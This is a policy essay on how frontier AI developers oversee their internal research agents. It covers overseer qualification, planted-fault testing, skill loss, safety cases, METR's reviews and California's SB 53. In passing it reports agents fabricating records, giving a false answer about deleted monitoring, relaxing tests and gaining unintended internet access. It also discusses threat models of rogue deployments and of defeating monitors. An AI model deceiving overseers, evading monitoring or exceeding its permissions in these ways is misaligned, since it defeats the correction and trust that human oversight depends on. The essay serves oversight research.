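METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what this right allows in practice. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. Readers know that something is missing and roughly why it matters, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says could often plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Trusting METR's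 interpretation is better than trusting Anthropic's, provided METR really is independent.

Even a fully independent evaluator has limited time. METR has six people at Anthropic to look into the work of tens of thousands of agents. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He had no stake in OpenAI's launch dates, but like its engineers, he couldn't read everything himself and so had a reason to accept an agent's summary.

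## What should qualify a person to supervise a research agent?

An overseer with no stake in the result can still miss a serious fault if she doesn't understand the work. For example, a reviewer can't tell that an agent has relaxed the wrong test in the data filter unless she knows that two financial reports that differ only in their figures can both be worth keeping.

Competence is the demonstrated ability to supervise a research agent, and qualification is the formal decision, based on evidence, that a person has it. Authority is permission to act on the supervisor's judgement, for example by blocking a change or stopping a run. People can have one without the others. An engineer may judge agents' work very well without ever having been tested, and a manager may have the power to stop a run without being able to tell whether he should. The staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue on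 27 June may have failed to recognise the danger, or they may have doubted that they could call off the test. Training would help only with recognising the danger.

### How a reactor operator earns a licence and keeps it

In the United States, anyone who works the controls of a nuclear power reactor, or directs someone who does, needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Trainees can work the controls only while a licensed operator is present. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987), the relevant federal regulations, sets out the steps for getting a licence.

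Applicants first go through training, and the NRC can approve a plant's entire course if the plant bases it on an analysis of the job and revises it according to how graduates perform at work. Each applicant must make at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity (roughly, the chain reaction's tendency to speed up or slow down), either at the plant or on a simulator. The employer must also show that it needs another operator, and a doctor must examine the applicant.

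The written exam for reactor operators samples 14 subjects, including reactor physics and emergency procedures. The exam for senior operators, who direct the others, adds seven more, including how to choose the right procedure in an emergency.

Applicants then take an operating test, which consists of a walk through the plant and, usually, a simulator session. They must interpret alarms and respond correctly, control the reactor in abnormal conditions, and work as part of the control-room team. The simulator must react as the plant would. If applicants use it for their five practice changes, its physics must also match the plant's most recent load of fuel.

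Nuclear plants can write their own examinations, subject to the NRC's approval. When the NRC introduced this arrangement, it explained that its own examiners would still conduct and grade the simulator and walk-through parts, because these test performance most directly (NRC, 1998). An employer that urgently needs staff therefore can't pass its own candidates.

The licence covers one facility and the controls named in the licence. To stay active, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under a licensed colleague's direction before returning. The licence expires after six years, or as soon as the operator leaves the job.

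Operators also have to requalify throughout those six years. Each requalification programme lasts at most two years and includes a new written examination and an annual operating test. Operators rehearse a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, although many will never face either. People who respond to alerts at an AI company are in a similar position, because the most important alert may come once in several years.

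### How a controller qualifies for one piece of airspace

European air traffic controllers qualify in stages, each narrower than the one before. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, reproduces the rules in *ATCO.B.001 Student air traffic controller licence*. To get a student licence, a trainee must complete initial training and meet medical and language requirements. The licence allows them to handle real aircraft under an instructor's supervision. It carries a rating for a type of service, such as control around an airport or radar control of a wide area.

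To work alone, a controller also needs a unit endorsement for a particular sector or working position, which requires further training and an assessment at that unit. Some controllers work in remote towers, which handle an airport's traffic from another location. EASA's guidance sets a separate endorsement for each of those airports, even if the same person handles them all from one desk.

*Requirements for the Licensing of Air Traffic Controllers*, the 2015 regulation behind these rules, treats an endorsement as a sign of both skill and official authorisation, but only for the airspace in question.

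An endorsement lasts at most three years. Each unit must have a competence scheme that sets minimum working hours and a longest permitted break, which can't exceed 90 days. To extend the endorsement, a controller must work those hours, take refresher training and be assessed again. Assessors watch controllers handle live traffic and mostly use simulators to test how they respond to emergencies. According to EASA's guidance, a controller who fails any part of the assessment shouldn't work that position until they pass.

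An October 2025 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2143* (2025), makes the assessments more demanding, mostly from January 2029. Assessors must observe a person several times in several contexts, and training organisations must check that different assessors judge the same performance consistently. Candidates need 75 per cent in the theory examinations of their initial training, but in the practical assessments they must perform consistently in every required competency.

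The amended rules also forbid controllers to work when they doubt they can do so safely. An equivalent rule for code reviewers would require them to hand back changes they don't understand. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they sometimes approved such changes.

We can't tell from either set of rules how many accidents licensing prevents. Both also apply to jobs in which experts largely agree on the correct response, whereas research often has no agreed answer. But some of their features don't depend on such agreement. Both tie a person's authority to a particular place, require recent practice, and test what people do as well as what they know.

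### What do technical standards require?

Outside licensed professions, standards usually leave the details of qualifications to the company. IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, requires organisations to ensure that people with safety responsibilities are competent for their specific duties, and to document that competence. They must consider, among other things, how serious a failure could be, how new the technology is and how relevant a person's earlier experience is. This was only guidance in the first edition and became a requirement in the 2010 edition.

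By those criteria, supervisors of research agents would need to meet a strict standard. The technology is new, an error can pass into later models, and six months' experience with one agent may only partly apply to its successor.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, is more general. It requires a company to decide what competence people need if their work affects the performance of its AI, ensure that they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence. Where people fall short, the company must act and check whether that worked. It can choose its own test of competence, or decide that no test is necessary.

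Anthropic obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025, but the certificate doesn't show what competence the company expects of people who review agents' work, or whether it has set any requirement specifically for them. No frontier developer appears to have published a course or test that employees must pass before they supervise research agents. Developers may well train staff privately, and OpenAI's planned rules on what staff must escalate would be useful material for a course. But outsiders can't tell how much preparation the person who answers an alert has had.

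### What would an overseer need to know?

A qualification could start with an analysis of the job, as the nuclear rules do. The incidents of 2026 give a fair idea of what that analysis would find.

The overseer needs to know the research task well enough to recognise a wrong result that looks right. For a training data filter, this means knowing which documents training requires and which kinds are easy to mistake for duplicates. An examiner could test this by giving the overseer a finished experiment with a hidden flaw and asking what further evidence they would want before relying on it.

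A supervisor also needs to know how the current model tends to fail. OpenAI's agents have fabricated replacement records, and one of them interpreted a ban on Slack messages as covering security alerts too. An engineer who knows this will ask for the original records and write "keep all monitoring on" in her instructions. A general course on AI safety wouldn't teach her these habits, because they are responses to the faults of particular models.

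People who overestimate the monitors may check less themselves. An overseer should know that a monitor built to catch misconduct can miss an honest mistake, that people read only a sample of sessions and leave most unread, and that a high-priority alert may not page anyone during ordinary coding. To test this, an examiner could describe several sessions and ask which ones a person would hear about, and how soon.

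Finally, the overseer has to know how to stop a run, when to stop it, and what damage stopping it could do. A company could test this with a simulator, much as the NRC does. It could mix the records of 27 June with records of ordinary hacking tests, show them to responders under time pressure, and measure how often they stop the right runs and how long they take.

Few people need all of this in equal depth. A code reviewer relies mostly on knowledge of the task, while an alert responder relies mostly on knowing when to stop the agent. These roles could have separate ratings, as in air traffic control, with an endorsement for a particular combination of task and agents, such as reviewing changes to training data made by one family of agents.

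A person should probably need such an endorsement to approve an agent's action, but not to pause an agent. A mistaken approval can do much more harm than a mistaken pause, which usually wastes some computing time. A developer could therefore let any employee pause an agent and require a qualified person to restart it.

Managers who decide whether staff may use a model need a different test, because they judge a safety argument and seldom read code. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the manager write a statement claiming to understand enough for one particular decision. To support the claim, the manager would have to show that they can reason about the system and its safety argument, explain them, predict what would happen in new circumstances, challenge weak points, and revise their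 view. The manager would also list what they don't understand and whether it matters.

A test of understanding would catch a manager who has read only the summary of a safety case. That risk grows if AI also wrote the safety case. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for a fictional robotics company that was deciding whether to use a coding agent. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so we don't know whether they distinguish people who understand from people who talk well.

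### How many planted faults are enough?

An examination can show that a reviewer knows about faults, but planted faults show whether she catches them. Suppose a developer plants 29 harmless faults among her ordinary pull requests and she finds them all. If her true catch rate were 90 per cent, the chance of a perfect score would be

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

or just under 5 per cent. At any lower catch rate, the chance would be smaller still. The result therefore supports a catch rate above 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With 28 faults the chance would be 5.2 per cent, so 28 isn't quite enough.

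For any catch rate *p*, the developer needs the smallest number *n* for which *p*ⁿ is no more than 0.05. The number rises steeply with the claim, and a single miss raises it by more than half:

| Catch rate to support, with 95% confidence | Faults needed if she misses none | Faults needed if she misses one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The confidence figure is easy to misread. If a company tested 100 reviewers who each caught exactly 90 per cent of faults, about five would get a perfect score by luck. If those who failed could retake the test once, about nine would pass in total. The test would also fail most good reviewers, since someone who catches 95 per cent of faults has only a 23 per cent chance of finding all 29. A fairer test would be longer and allow some misses.

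The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch each fault, that one catch doesn't affect the next, and that the planted faults resemble real ones. Her results on twenty-nine deleted tests are weak evidence of whether she would notice a subtle error in the statistics. A reviewer who objected to every change would get a perfect score, so the developer also has to count her objections to sound changes.

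Reviewers must also behave as they usually do during the test. They will probably check more carefully if they know they are being tested, and they miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. The developer should therefore plant faults sparingly, although this makes the test slower. If one change in 20 contains a planted fault and an engineer reviews ten changes a week, she will see 29 planted faults in 58 weeks and 299 in eleven and a half years.

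Pooling results across a team is faster. Thirty such reviewers would together meet 15 planted faults a week, so a developer could test the 90 per cent claim in two weeks and the 99 per cent claim in about 20. But this measures the team's average, which can hide a few people who miss many faults. The developer could test individuals in a day or two by packing many faults into a simulated session, but it would have to allow for their scores probably being too high.

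The same reviewers may need to be tested again when the model changes. Suppose a reviewer catches 95 per cent of an agent's careless errors and 70 per cent of its plausible ones. If 80 per cent of the old model's errors are careless, she catches 90 per cent overall. If the new model makes far fewer careless errors, so that 70 per cent of its errors are plausible ones, she catches only 77.5 per cent. Fewer errors may still get through, because the new model makes fewer, but the developer can no longer use the old catch rate in a safety argument.

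### Do people lose the skills that supervision needs?

The licensing rules require regular practice so that people keep their skills. An overseer of agents gets plenty of practice at reading and approving, but good reviewing depends on being able to write and debug code, and this practice may not maintain that ability.

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. It also interviewed 53 people and examined how staff used its coding agent (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reports that the tools made employees more productive but left some worried that their skills would decline. Anthropic called this problem a paradox of supervision, because using Claude well requires skills that using it may erode. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced users, 12 of whom feared losing their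 understanding of their code.

These are worries rather than measurements. Anthropic's survey is also now mainly of historical interest, because Claude leads far more of the company's research than it did when the survey was done. Staff therefore have more opportunity to lose their skills.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a related effect directly. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research through the company's fellowship programme. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could consult an AI assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write both programs for them. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz about Trio without AI.

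According to Anthropic, the developers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others averaged 67. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). It was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill closest to finding an agent's mistakes. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

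The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned by doing so. Some people also learned well with AI. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, while four who left all the coding to it averaged 39 per cent and finished less than three minutes earlier. These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious developers may simply have asked better questions.

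Experience doesn't seem to have prevented AI use from reducing learning, since the developers without AI did better on the quiz at every level of experience. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The quiz came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the gap would last. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require less thought from the user. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only a chatbot.

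The experiment also measured skills that people failed to gain, but a developer's senior staff may lose skills they already have. The best evidence on this comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies they did without AI was 22 per cent. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall.

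Together, these results make it reasonable to worry that overseers will lose skill, though nobody appears to have measured this in people who supervise research agents. A developer could measure it by having its reviewers debug an unfamiliar program without AI once a quarter and comparing their results over time. The exercise would also give the reviewers some of the practice they are missing.

### Would a qualification be worth having?

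Agents may soon know more than the people who supervise them, and no course will enable an engineer to follow every argument a stronger researcher could make. But she can often check a result she couldn't have produced. If an agent writes a faster data filter, she could run the old and new filters on the same 1,000 documents and read the ones that only one filter keeps. She could also use network logs to see what the agent connected to. Like a reactor operator, who doesn't have to be able to design a reactor, she must know the system's limits and how to shut it down.

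Such checks work where a mistake has effects that are easy to observe. They are much weaker if an agent reports, say, that a new training method makes models more honest, because that conclusion is hard to test. A team can understand more than one person can, with one member who knows the experiment, another who knows how the model tends to behave and a third who knows the infrastructure. Barrett and colleagues expect the most critical decisions to rely on understanding spread across people and documents in this way. If the whole team still can't judge a result, its list of what nobody understands gives the company a reason not to let the agent act on that result.

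A second difficulty is that developers replace models faster than they could write a course for each one. But much of an overseer's knowledge still applies to a new model, including knowledge of the research, the permissions and the procedure for stopping a run. A short briefing at each upgrade could cover the new model's particular failures. Similarly, European air traffic controllers take conversion training when their working environment changes, rather than repeating their initial training. The developer could require a second approval for risky changes until the team has finished its two-week test on the new model.

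Qualifications can also become formalities. In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of its nuclear missile officers had cheated, or known of cheating, on their regular proficiency tests. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but the officers believed their careers depended on scoring 100. A developer that sacked or held back everyone who missed one planted fault out of 29 would create the same pressure, and its reviewers would soon learn to warn one another about the faults. It would get more honest results if it used misses to decide who needs training or fewer reviews. An embedded evaluator could choose the faults and grade the answers, as NRC examiners grade operating tests, so that managers with a deadline couldn't make the test easier.

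Requiring every engineer who uses an agent to qualify would be a considerable burden, since nearly all engineers at these companies use one. A developer could first require this of the people who approve changes to training data, safety tests and monitors, and of those who answer alerts. Other engineers could continue to supervise their own agents on work that is easy to reverse.

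## Why do published safety arguments often leave internal use out?

A developer that tested whether its reviewers catch deliberately planted faults could cite the results when arguing that its internal models are safe. No published safety argument appears to include such results. Anthropic's arguments now address internal use and OpenAI's do so in part, although critics often say that published safety arguments ignore it altogether.

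### What the documents cover now

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Staff use both "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

OpenAI covers internal use across several documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets round oversight. OpenAI (2026) published this framework on 28 May and said its purpose was to show how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The older *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's posts on monitoring add much of the practical detail.

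In the table, a dash means that the point isn't established either way, not that the company ignores it.

| | Internal use | Misuse by insiders | Human review, with measured performance | Staff competence | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Yes, at length | Partly. Its security standard excludes insiders close to the weights | Describes review, but no known catch rate | – | Wants outside reviewers to be disinterested |
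| **OpenAI** | In some cases | – | Gives response times, but no known catch rate | – | Directors must put the mission first in safety decisions |
| **Google DeepMind** | Yes, in its June roadmap for monitoring agents | – | Describes monitors, but no known catch rate for people | – | – |
| **Meta** | Took part in METR's study of internal agents | – | – | – | – |
| **xAI** | – | – | – | – | – |

METR's study is an outside assessment of Meta, not a safety argument by Meta. xAI isn't among the study's four companies. METR let participants withdraw without public notice, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI refused, withdrew or was never invited. thezvi recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. If that is accurate, it may be unclear whose job it is to write a safety argument.

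Published safety arguments now cover internal use better than any other subject, but they mostly leave out the quality of human oversight. Even Anthropic's long argument about misalignment leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes, as thezvi points out. That limit is reasonable for an analysis of deliberate sabotage, but much of a code reviewer's job is to catch honest mistakes.

### Habits formed around public release

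Developers have usually explained a model's safety in a system card, which they publish when they release the model. A model that stays inside the company has no release to prompt one. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. A rule that required a report only at release would not have covered Model 2.

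An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that they typically provided for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. But a test during training leads to a public document only if someone decides to write one.

Developers also designed their early safeguards mainly against outsiders. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had so far come into force mainly to address serious misuse by humans. In practice, this meant filtering customers' questions and protecting the model weights from theft. Code reviewers play no part in filtering customers' questions, so developers have little reason to mention them in an argument about those filters.

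Trust in staff is harder to document as a cause, because it mostly shows in what a company chooses not to analyse. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 set aside harm that people intend. In August, however, Anthropic used the last of its eight claims to address misalignment that someone engineers on purpose. It argued that a saboteur would struggle to plant such behaviour undetected and that few people would have a motive to try. The argument about motive depends partly on trust, and it is weak against a foreign agent, who has a motive by definition.

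The narrow scope may have a more innocent explanation. A disloyal engineer could help a misaligned model or misuse a loyal one, so an analyst who considers both people and models has many more combinations to examine. Leaving people out makes the analysis manageable, but the resulting safety argument covers only part of the risk.

Safety reports also take time to prepare, so they can be out of date when they are published. Anthropic's first report of this kind took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). When it came out in October 2025, it covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The August 2026 report describes the situation on 15 July, a month before publication.

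The fast pace of model development better explains why published safety arguments leave out internal models than why they leave out the employees who oversee them. How a company trains its reviewers, how much time it gives them and who can overrule them don't change with every model. The company would need to retest how often reviewers catch problems after a major upgrade, but if it publishes twice a year, it could report its latest figures and when they were measured.

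### What would disclosure cost?

The other reasons concern what a company might lose by publishing. Charnock and colleagues describe these possible losses for each of four kinds of information and propose a way to reduce each one.

| Information | Examples of what they would ask | Main costs | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | How internal models differ from public ones, and their share of the company's internal computing | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to speed up | Delay publication, or give summary figures |
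| **Usage** | What tasks the models do, how long they run without human direction, and what share of changes to training pipelines an expert reviews | Reveals working methods and may look bad | Publish a summary and give the details to trusted outsiders |
| **Safety measures** | Which safeguards apply and how the company has tested them | Could show attackers the weak points | Publish general alignment methods, but share details of monitors securely |
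| **Governance** | Which uses are banned, who has access and how staff report incidents | May look bad, and could discourage the company from examining itself | Let outsiders carry out confidential reviews |

One proposal is for developers to report whenever internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Companies that find the full list of questions too much could focus on four: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how far internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards apply, and how much of the training pipeline a person reviews. The proposal is for a regular report rather than an extra section in system cards, because system cards would leave out research that isn't linked to a particular release.

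Protecting trade secrets is a convincing reason to withhold some information about internal use. If a developer disclosed a sudden rise in computing for internal use, a rival could infer that a large project is under way. But a rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model from the share of planted faults that reviewers catch.

The worry about instructing attackers also applies more to some information than to other information. Details of a monitor's rules would help a malicious employee, so no developer should publish them. An average catch rate would help her much less, since she already knows roughly how closely her colleagues read each other's code. The rate could still help an outsider decide whether to recruit someone.

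Giving sensitive details to a trusted outsider can also make a system safer. In March 2026 David Rein of METR reported that he had found several new weaknesses during three weeks of testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. Charnock and colleagues use his work as an example of how a company can benefit from giving such access.

Companies seem most likely to withhold figures about people because they fear embarrassment. A company that admitted its reviewers missed 40 per cent of planted faults would look worse than a rival that had never run the test. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't fully solve this, because a regulator may also find the result inadequate. They still think a company benefits from finding the problem before it causes an incident. That is true in the long run, but the manager who orders the test may have to explain the result soon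 afterwards.

The scheme proposed by Charnock and colleagues also leaves out most of the human side. It includes who has access and what rules apply to staff, but its example questions don't cover how reviewers qualify, what share of faults they catch or whether they gain from approving the work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a later version could track the defects reviewers find, but they think private summaries to regulators may be a better place for these figures, which might expose gaps in oversight.

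Anyone relying on these disclosures would also have to trust the company. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can hardly verify a report without access to the internal systems. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), similarly describes Anthropic's risk reports as valuable for transparency but still largely dependent on self-reporting.

### How Anthropic's argument changed

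Anthropic (2025) concluded in its October pilot report that misaligned models posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of contributing substantially to a later catastrophe through their own actions. It based this on capability tests, alignment audits, monitoring data and experience with similar models. It found this evidence strongly reassuring about harms that would require a model to work reliably and undetected for a long time, and less reassuring about others. It then examined nine specific routes to catastrophe.

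Staff had a modest part in the pilot's argument. Besides monitoring of pull requests, Anthropic counted informal monitoring, in which employees who use a model every day may notice something odd. Thousands of hours of daily use could reveal a frequent fault, but they are much weaker evidence about a rare fault that looks plausible, the kind that participants in the coding experiments tended to miss.

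In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar argument for Opus 4.6, based on three claims. First, Anthropic had little reason to expect dangerous hidden goals, given its past models and how it trains them. Second, it found no such goals in its alignment assessment. Third, the model was unlikely to have undermined that assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. The first *Risk Report*, published later that month, used the same structure.

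In the February report's assessment of automated research, employees had a different role, as Anthropic used their opinions as evidence. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to determine that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. From this, Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was very low.

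Sixteen people are very few for such an important conclusion. Even if 17 per cent of staff disagreed, a random sample of sixteen would still have about a 5 per cent chance of being unanimous. The minority might matter most, because a researcher who has learned to get far more out of the model knows something the others don't. The respondents might also have had reasons to say no, since few people like to call their own work replaceable, and a yes could have led to stricter safeguards on a tool they use all day. Nobody has shown that either motive affected the answers.

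In April, Anthropic published a separate assessment of Mythos Preview. Three days later, it corrected a passage about attempts to defeat its monitoring. The testers had attacked one key component, not the full system. The distinction matters to a safety argument about staff, because staff who respond to alerts can act only on what the full system passes on to them.

By August the argument had grown to eight claims. Anthropic acknowledges that if the central claim, that the models cannot do serious harm covertly, is wrong, many of the others fail too. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

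Employees matter most in the claim about limiting damage. For reversible harms, Anthropic argues that a harmful model would probably have to try many times, that many of those attempts would happen where a monitor is running, and that Anthropic would probably detect at least one and then probably stop the harm. Stopping it depends heavily on employees, who investigate the alert and decide how to respond.

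thezvi doubts the step about detection. In Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests, he notes, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. Anthropic could reply that it sampled this traffic very thinly, whereas it monitors much of its ordinary internal use. That is a fair distinction, but the company didn't recognise the gap until it went looking.

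OpenAI has instead required an approved safety case for each research job in which a model acts as an agent. These cases could address a job's permissions and supervision much more specifically than a company-wide report could. But internal approval doesn't let outsiders judge the argument, and the person who approves it may need the job's results.

### What did METR's reviews find?

METR has checked several of these arguments. METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic's pilot that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It mainly disagreed about what it called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. It thought Opus 4 could in theory reason this way without it being obvious in Anthropic's evaluations, but considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. It also recommended that Anthropic track incidents, run more tests and filter its training data.

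METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the February *Sabotage Risk Report* and other material. Anthropic was still changing its argument during this outside review. METR first reviewed the 11 February text, then a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March.

METR was more critical of the February section on automated research. METR (2026), which again had access to private material, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk, though the claim could still be correct. When METR later reviewed the same section in the August report, it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

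For the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether, between 16 February and 16 March, agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs by itself without anyone's knowledge or permission.

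METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. It expected the robustness that agents could plausibly achieve to rise substantially within months. The definition depends partly on staff, because a deployment is rogue only if people don't know about it or haven't allowed it. But METR was reassured mainly by what the agents couldn't yet do, not by evidence that staff would reliably catch them.

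In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls its work the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date, but it is open about the compromises. Companies could redact private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Its staff sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and they tried not to invite comparisons between companies. So readers can't tell from the report whether Meta's overseers do better than Google's.

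METR's October review found that human review at Anthropic lagged by days. A person who reads an alert several days late can still help the company learn from it, and may stop a slow attempt at sabotage. But a review that late can't be the main reason to think a fast attempt would fail, so for now much of the reassurance has to come from the AI's limited capabilities.

### What if a model needs only one attempt?

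Limited capabilities are a legitimate reason to consider a model safe. In its recommendations for the industry in the July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic accepts that an early safety argument may be simple and rely heavily on what the model can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests showing that the model can't do irreversible harm, and evidence that it isn't inclined to do such harm.

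That change may be close. Anthropic wrote in August that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in capability.

The claim that a harmful model would have to try many times is partly a claim about limited ability. As an invented example, suppose half of all attempts happen where a monitor is running, and the monitor flags half of those. Each attempt then has a 25 per cent chance of producing an alert. Suppose also that there is an 80 per cent chance that staff understand this kind of alert and act in time, and that if they misjudge it once they will misjudge it every time. After *n* attempts, the chance that they stop the model is

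0.8 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ)

| Attempts the model needs | Chance of at least one alert | Chance that staff stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 76% | 61% |
| 10 | 94% | 75% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 80% |

An unreliable model is almost certain to trigger alerts, but staff may misjudge them, so the chance of stopping it never rises above 80 per cent, however many attempts it makes. OpenAI's staff, for example, saw the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and let the tests continue. Over ten attempts, staff have a 75 per cent chance of stopping the model if the same people keep making the same mistake, but would have an 89 per cent chance if they judged each alert afresh.

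If a model needs only one attempt, the chance of stopping it falls to 20 per cent, even though the monitor and staff are no worse. Perfect staff would raise that chance only to 25 per cent, while a monitor that produced alerts twice as often would raise it to 40 per cent. Better staff therefore can't make up for poor monitoring. A developer would need much better coverage, or would have to hold back an agent's output until someone had checked it and know how well that check works.

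An argument that relies on capable agents must also account for their role in producing the evidence. Anthropic warns in its recommendations that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate it. An employee who signs off on an assessment after reading an AI's summary adds little independent evidence.

Anthropic recommends that once AI dramatically accelerates research, developers should also argue that even malicious employees with the highest access would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. One test for that stage is the doubling threshold, which Anthropic told investors in November it had met. Under this recommendation, the industry's safety arguments should now cover people like Anthropic's engineers and chief executive.

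Anthropic doesn't commit to following the recommendation unilaterally. Its own plan for this stage is to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by people and models. It also plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report, but thezvi notes that it hadn't.

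## What does the law require developers to report about internal use?

Most of what outsiders know about internal use comes from information developers publish voluntarily, but the law now requires some reporting. California's law has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. It is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally.

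### California

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies mainly to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The act deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have helped to make a weapon such as a biological one, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

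Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". It must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders.

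The developer decides what to promise in its framework but must then keep those promises. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which may encourage developers to make vague promises. For example, a promise of "appropriate human review" is much harder to break than a promise that a qualified engineer will read every change to the company's training code.

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public-records law. Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model, but only when they make it available to third parties, so this requirement doesn't cover Anthropic's unreleased Model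 2.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of critical incident involve actual injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

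Under this definition, many of the incidents of 2026 may not have been reportable. In October, an OpenAI agent gave a false answer about deleted monitoring. This looks like deception to subvert monitoring, but OpenAI could argue that one coding job didn't materially increase catastrophic risk. Relaxing a test in good faith, as an agent did in the data-filter example, clearly falls outside the definition, even if it ruins a large amount of training data.

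### Which employees can report a danger?

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who responds to alerts about dangerous agents should qualify. An engineer who reviews ordinary pull requests may not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

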